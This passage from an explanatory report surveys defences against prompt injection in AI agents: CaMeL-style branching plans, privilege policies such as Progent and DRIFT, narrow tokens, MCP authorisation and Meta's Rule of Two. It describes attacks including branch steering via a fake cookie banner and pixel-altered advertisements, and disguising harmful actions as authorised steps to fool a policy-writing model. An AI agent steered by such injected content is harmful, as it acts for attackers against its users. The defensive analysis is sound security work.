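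Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this setting by having the privileged model write a plan with many branches. At each branch, a quarantined model answers a question about the screen, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the software follows the matching branch. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo.

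Their results on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, suggest that such planning is possible, but that the agent completes fewer tasks and uses more tokens. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection, the protected agent completed 31 on its first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The higher figure assumes that the successful attempt can be identified. The design used nearly twice as many tokens as the unprotected agent, and a version based on FIDES, which calls the planner at every step, used about 30 times as many.

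An attacker can't add a new action to the plan, but can influence which branch the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the agent followed its routine for closing such banners, clicked it and landed on the attacker's site. They also changed an advertisement's pixels so that the quarantined model gave the wrong position for a button. Checking the screen with a second model didn't reliably stop either attack without also disrupting ordinary tasks. The tests didn't include CaMeL's data policies, which are difficult to apply to clicks.

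### Limiting the agent's authority

Labels require the developer to rebuild much of the agent. Giving the agent less authority is simpler. Each Friday, the bookkeeping assistant could receive a token that lets it read only the invoice folder and expires after an hour, instead of holding a permanent token for all the owner's mail. A thief who stole the Friday token would have little time to use it and couldn't send mail with it. A narrow token doesn't prevent harmful actions within its scope, such as an overpayment if the token permits payments. It also protects little if the company that runs the assistant stores a long-lasting refresh token beside it.

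Privilege policies can restrict an agent more narrowly than tokens can. A rule might allow payments only to listed accounts, or email only to addresses at the firm. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes these policies from information-flow control because they check each action against a rule without tracking where the data came from. Progent, the best-known example, can sit between an existing agent and its tools without changes to the agent. Its developers report that it cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent.

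Progent also lets a language model write the rules and update them during a task, so attackers can try to deceive that model. Narisetty and colleagues tried to exploit this by disguising harmful actions as necessary steps that the user had already authorised. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for both the agent and the rules. Progent lowered the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and the disguised attacks succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. The disguise may have made the commands less persuasive to the agent. While under attack, the agent completed 27.1 per cent of its users' tasks with Progent, compared with 45.2 per cent without it. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle, and their work has not been peer-reviewed.

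They argue that most defences of this type have been tested only against fixed attacks, which also made filters look better than they were. Ma and colleagues have since tested some of these defences with an adaptive attack. On GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 52.4 per cent of the time with no defence and 7.7 per cent with Progent. It raised the success rate against DRIFT from 2.6 to 6.4 per cent. DRIFT restricts the agent's actions but also uses a model to judge whether text conflicts with the user's task, and an attacker can mislead that model. CaMeL's protection does not depend on how an attack is worded, so rewording should not help an attacker if CaMeL's policy is correct.

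Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" (October 2025) is a guideline that an agent should do no more than two of the following in one session without supervision: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate with the outside world. The bookkeeping assistant does all three, so the rule would require a person's approval or some other reliable check. Willison welcomed the rule but objected that two of the three can be enough to cause harm. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and can change a public web page could deface it without access to private data. The rule can help designers spot dangerous combinations, but the combinations it allows aren't necessarily safe.

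Standards for agents' credentials are at an earlier stage. MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth. Since a revision in June 2025, they have required the agent's software to name the server each token is for, and required servers to reject tokens issued for any other server. Servers also may not pass the tokens they receive on to other services. These rules make it harder for one connector to misuse access meant for another. However, MCP makes authorisation optional, and a bank's server could follow every rule and still accept a draft payment to the wrong account. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper that invites comments on how existing identity standards could apply to agents, but imposes no requirements. If agents had identities of their own, a bank could at least tell the assistant's requests from the owner's.

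### Whether the rules cost too much

People use agents partly to avoid specifying every step, but a strict policy requires someone to specify those steps. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) adds that nobody can list every value a tool might legitimately receive. A policy for an AI travel agent, for example, would have to name every destination and landmark. General patterns help in some cases, such as a rule that allows any email address at the company.

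AgentGuardian tries to learn the policy instead. It records the agent's tool calls during a trial period, works out which inputs and sequences are normal, and then blocks or flags anything else. This saves work, but it assumes that no attack takes place during the trial. It might also block a legitimate action that did not occur then, such as an annual tax payment or the first invoice from a new supplier.

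The measured drops in task completion vary too much to support a general verdict. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Progent reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by up to 7 percentage points, and DRIFT reduced it by 18 to 25 points on two of the models. ROPE, which accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace the value back to the user, also reduced completion by at most 7 points. That result needs independent confirmation because several of the researchers who ran the tests also developed ROPE. FIDES reduced completion of banking tasks by far more.

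Attackers exploit some of the flexibility that strict designs remove. Agents were easiest to hijack when the user let outside content determine the action, and strict designs often block such tasks. If a firm wants its assistant to obey any instructions it finds in a file, the firm can't guarantee that strangers' instructions will have no effect. It can ask the owner to approve actions that a file instructs the assistant to take, but she may approve a harmful one.

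The objection is therefore much stronger for some agents than for others. The bookkeeping assistant repeats a few actions every week, and eight rules cover most of its work. The owner would lose little by confirming new suppliers and changed accounts herself. A general personal assistant might book a holiday one day and reorganise files the next, and nobody has shown how to write a policy for it that is both strict and convenient.

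The table compares these defences with others covered earlier. "Stops" means the defence prevents the attack if its software and policy are correct. "Narrows" means it makes the attack less likely or less harmful, and a dash means it doesn't address the attack. In the table, a false fact is either one in a field that outsiders may fill in, such as the amount on an invoice, or one that a model misreads as coming from a trusted source.

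| Defence | Injected command for an action outside the task | False fact | Planted memory | Stolen token | Tool call altered by a relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Narrows | – | Narrows | – | – |
| Random identifiers | – | Narrows | – | – | – |
| Plan-then-execute | Stops | – | Narrows | – | – |
| Dual-model design | Stops | Narrows | Narrows | – | – |
| Information-flow control | Stops | Narrows | Narrows | – | – |
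| Privilege policies | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | – | Narrows |
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | Narrows | – | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows |
| Human approval | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | – | Narrows |
| Signed model replies | – | – | – | – | Stops |
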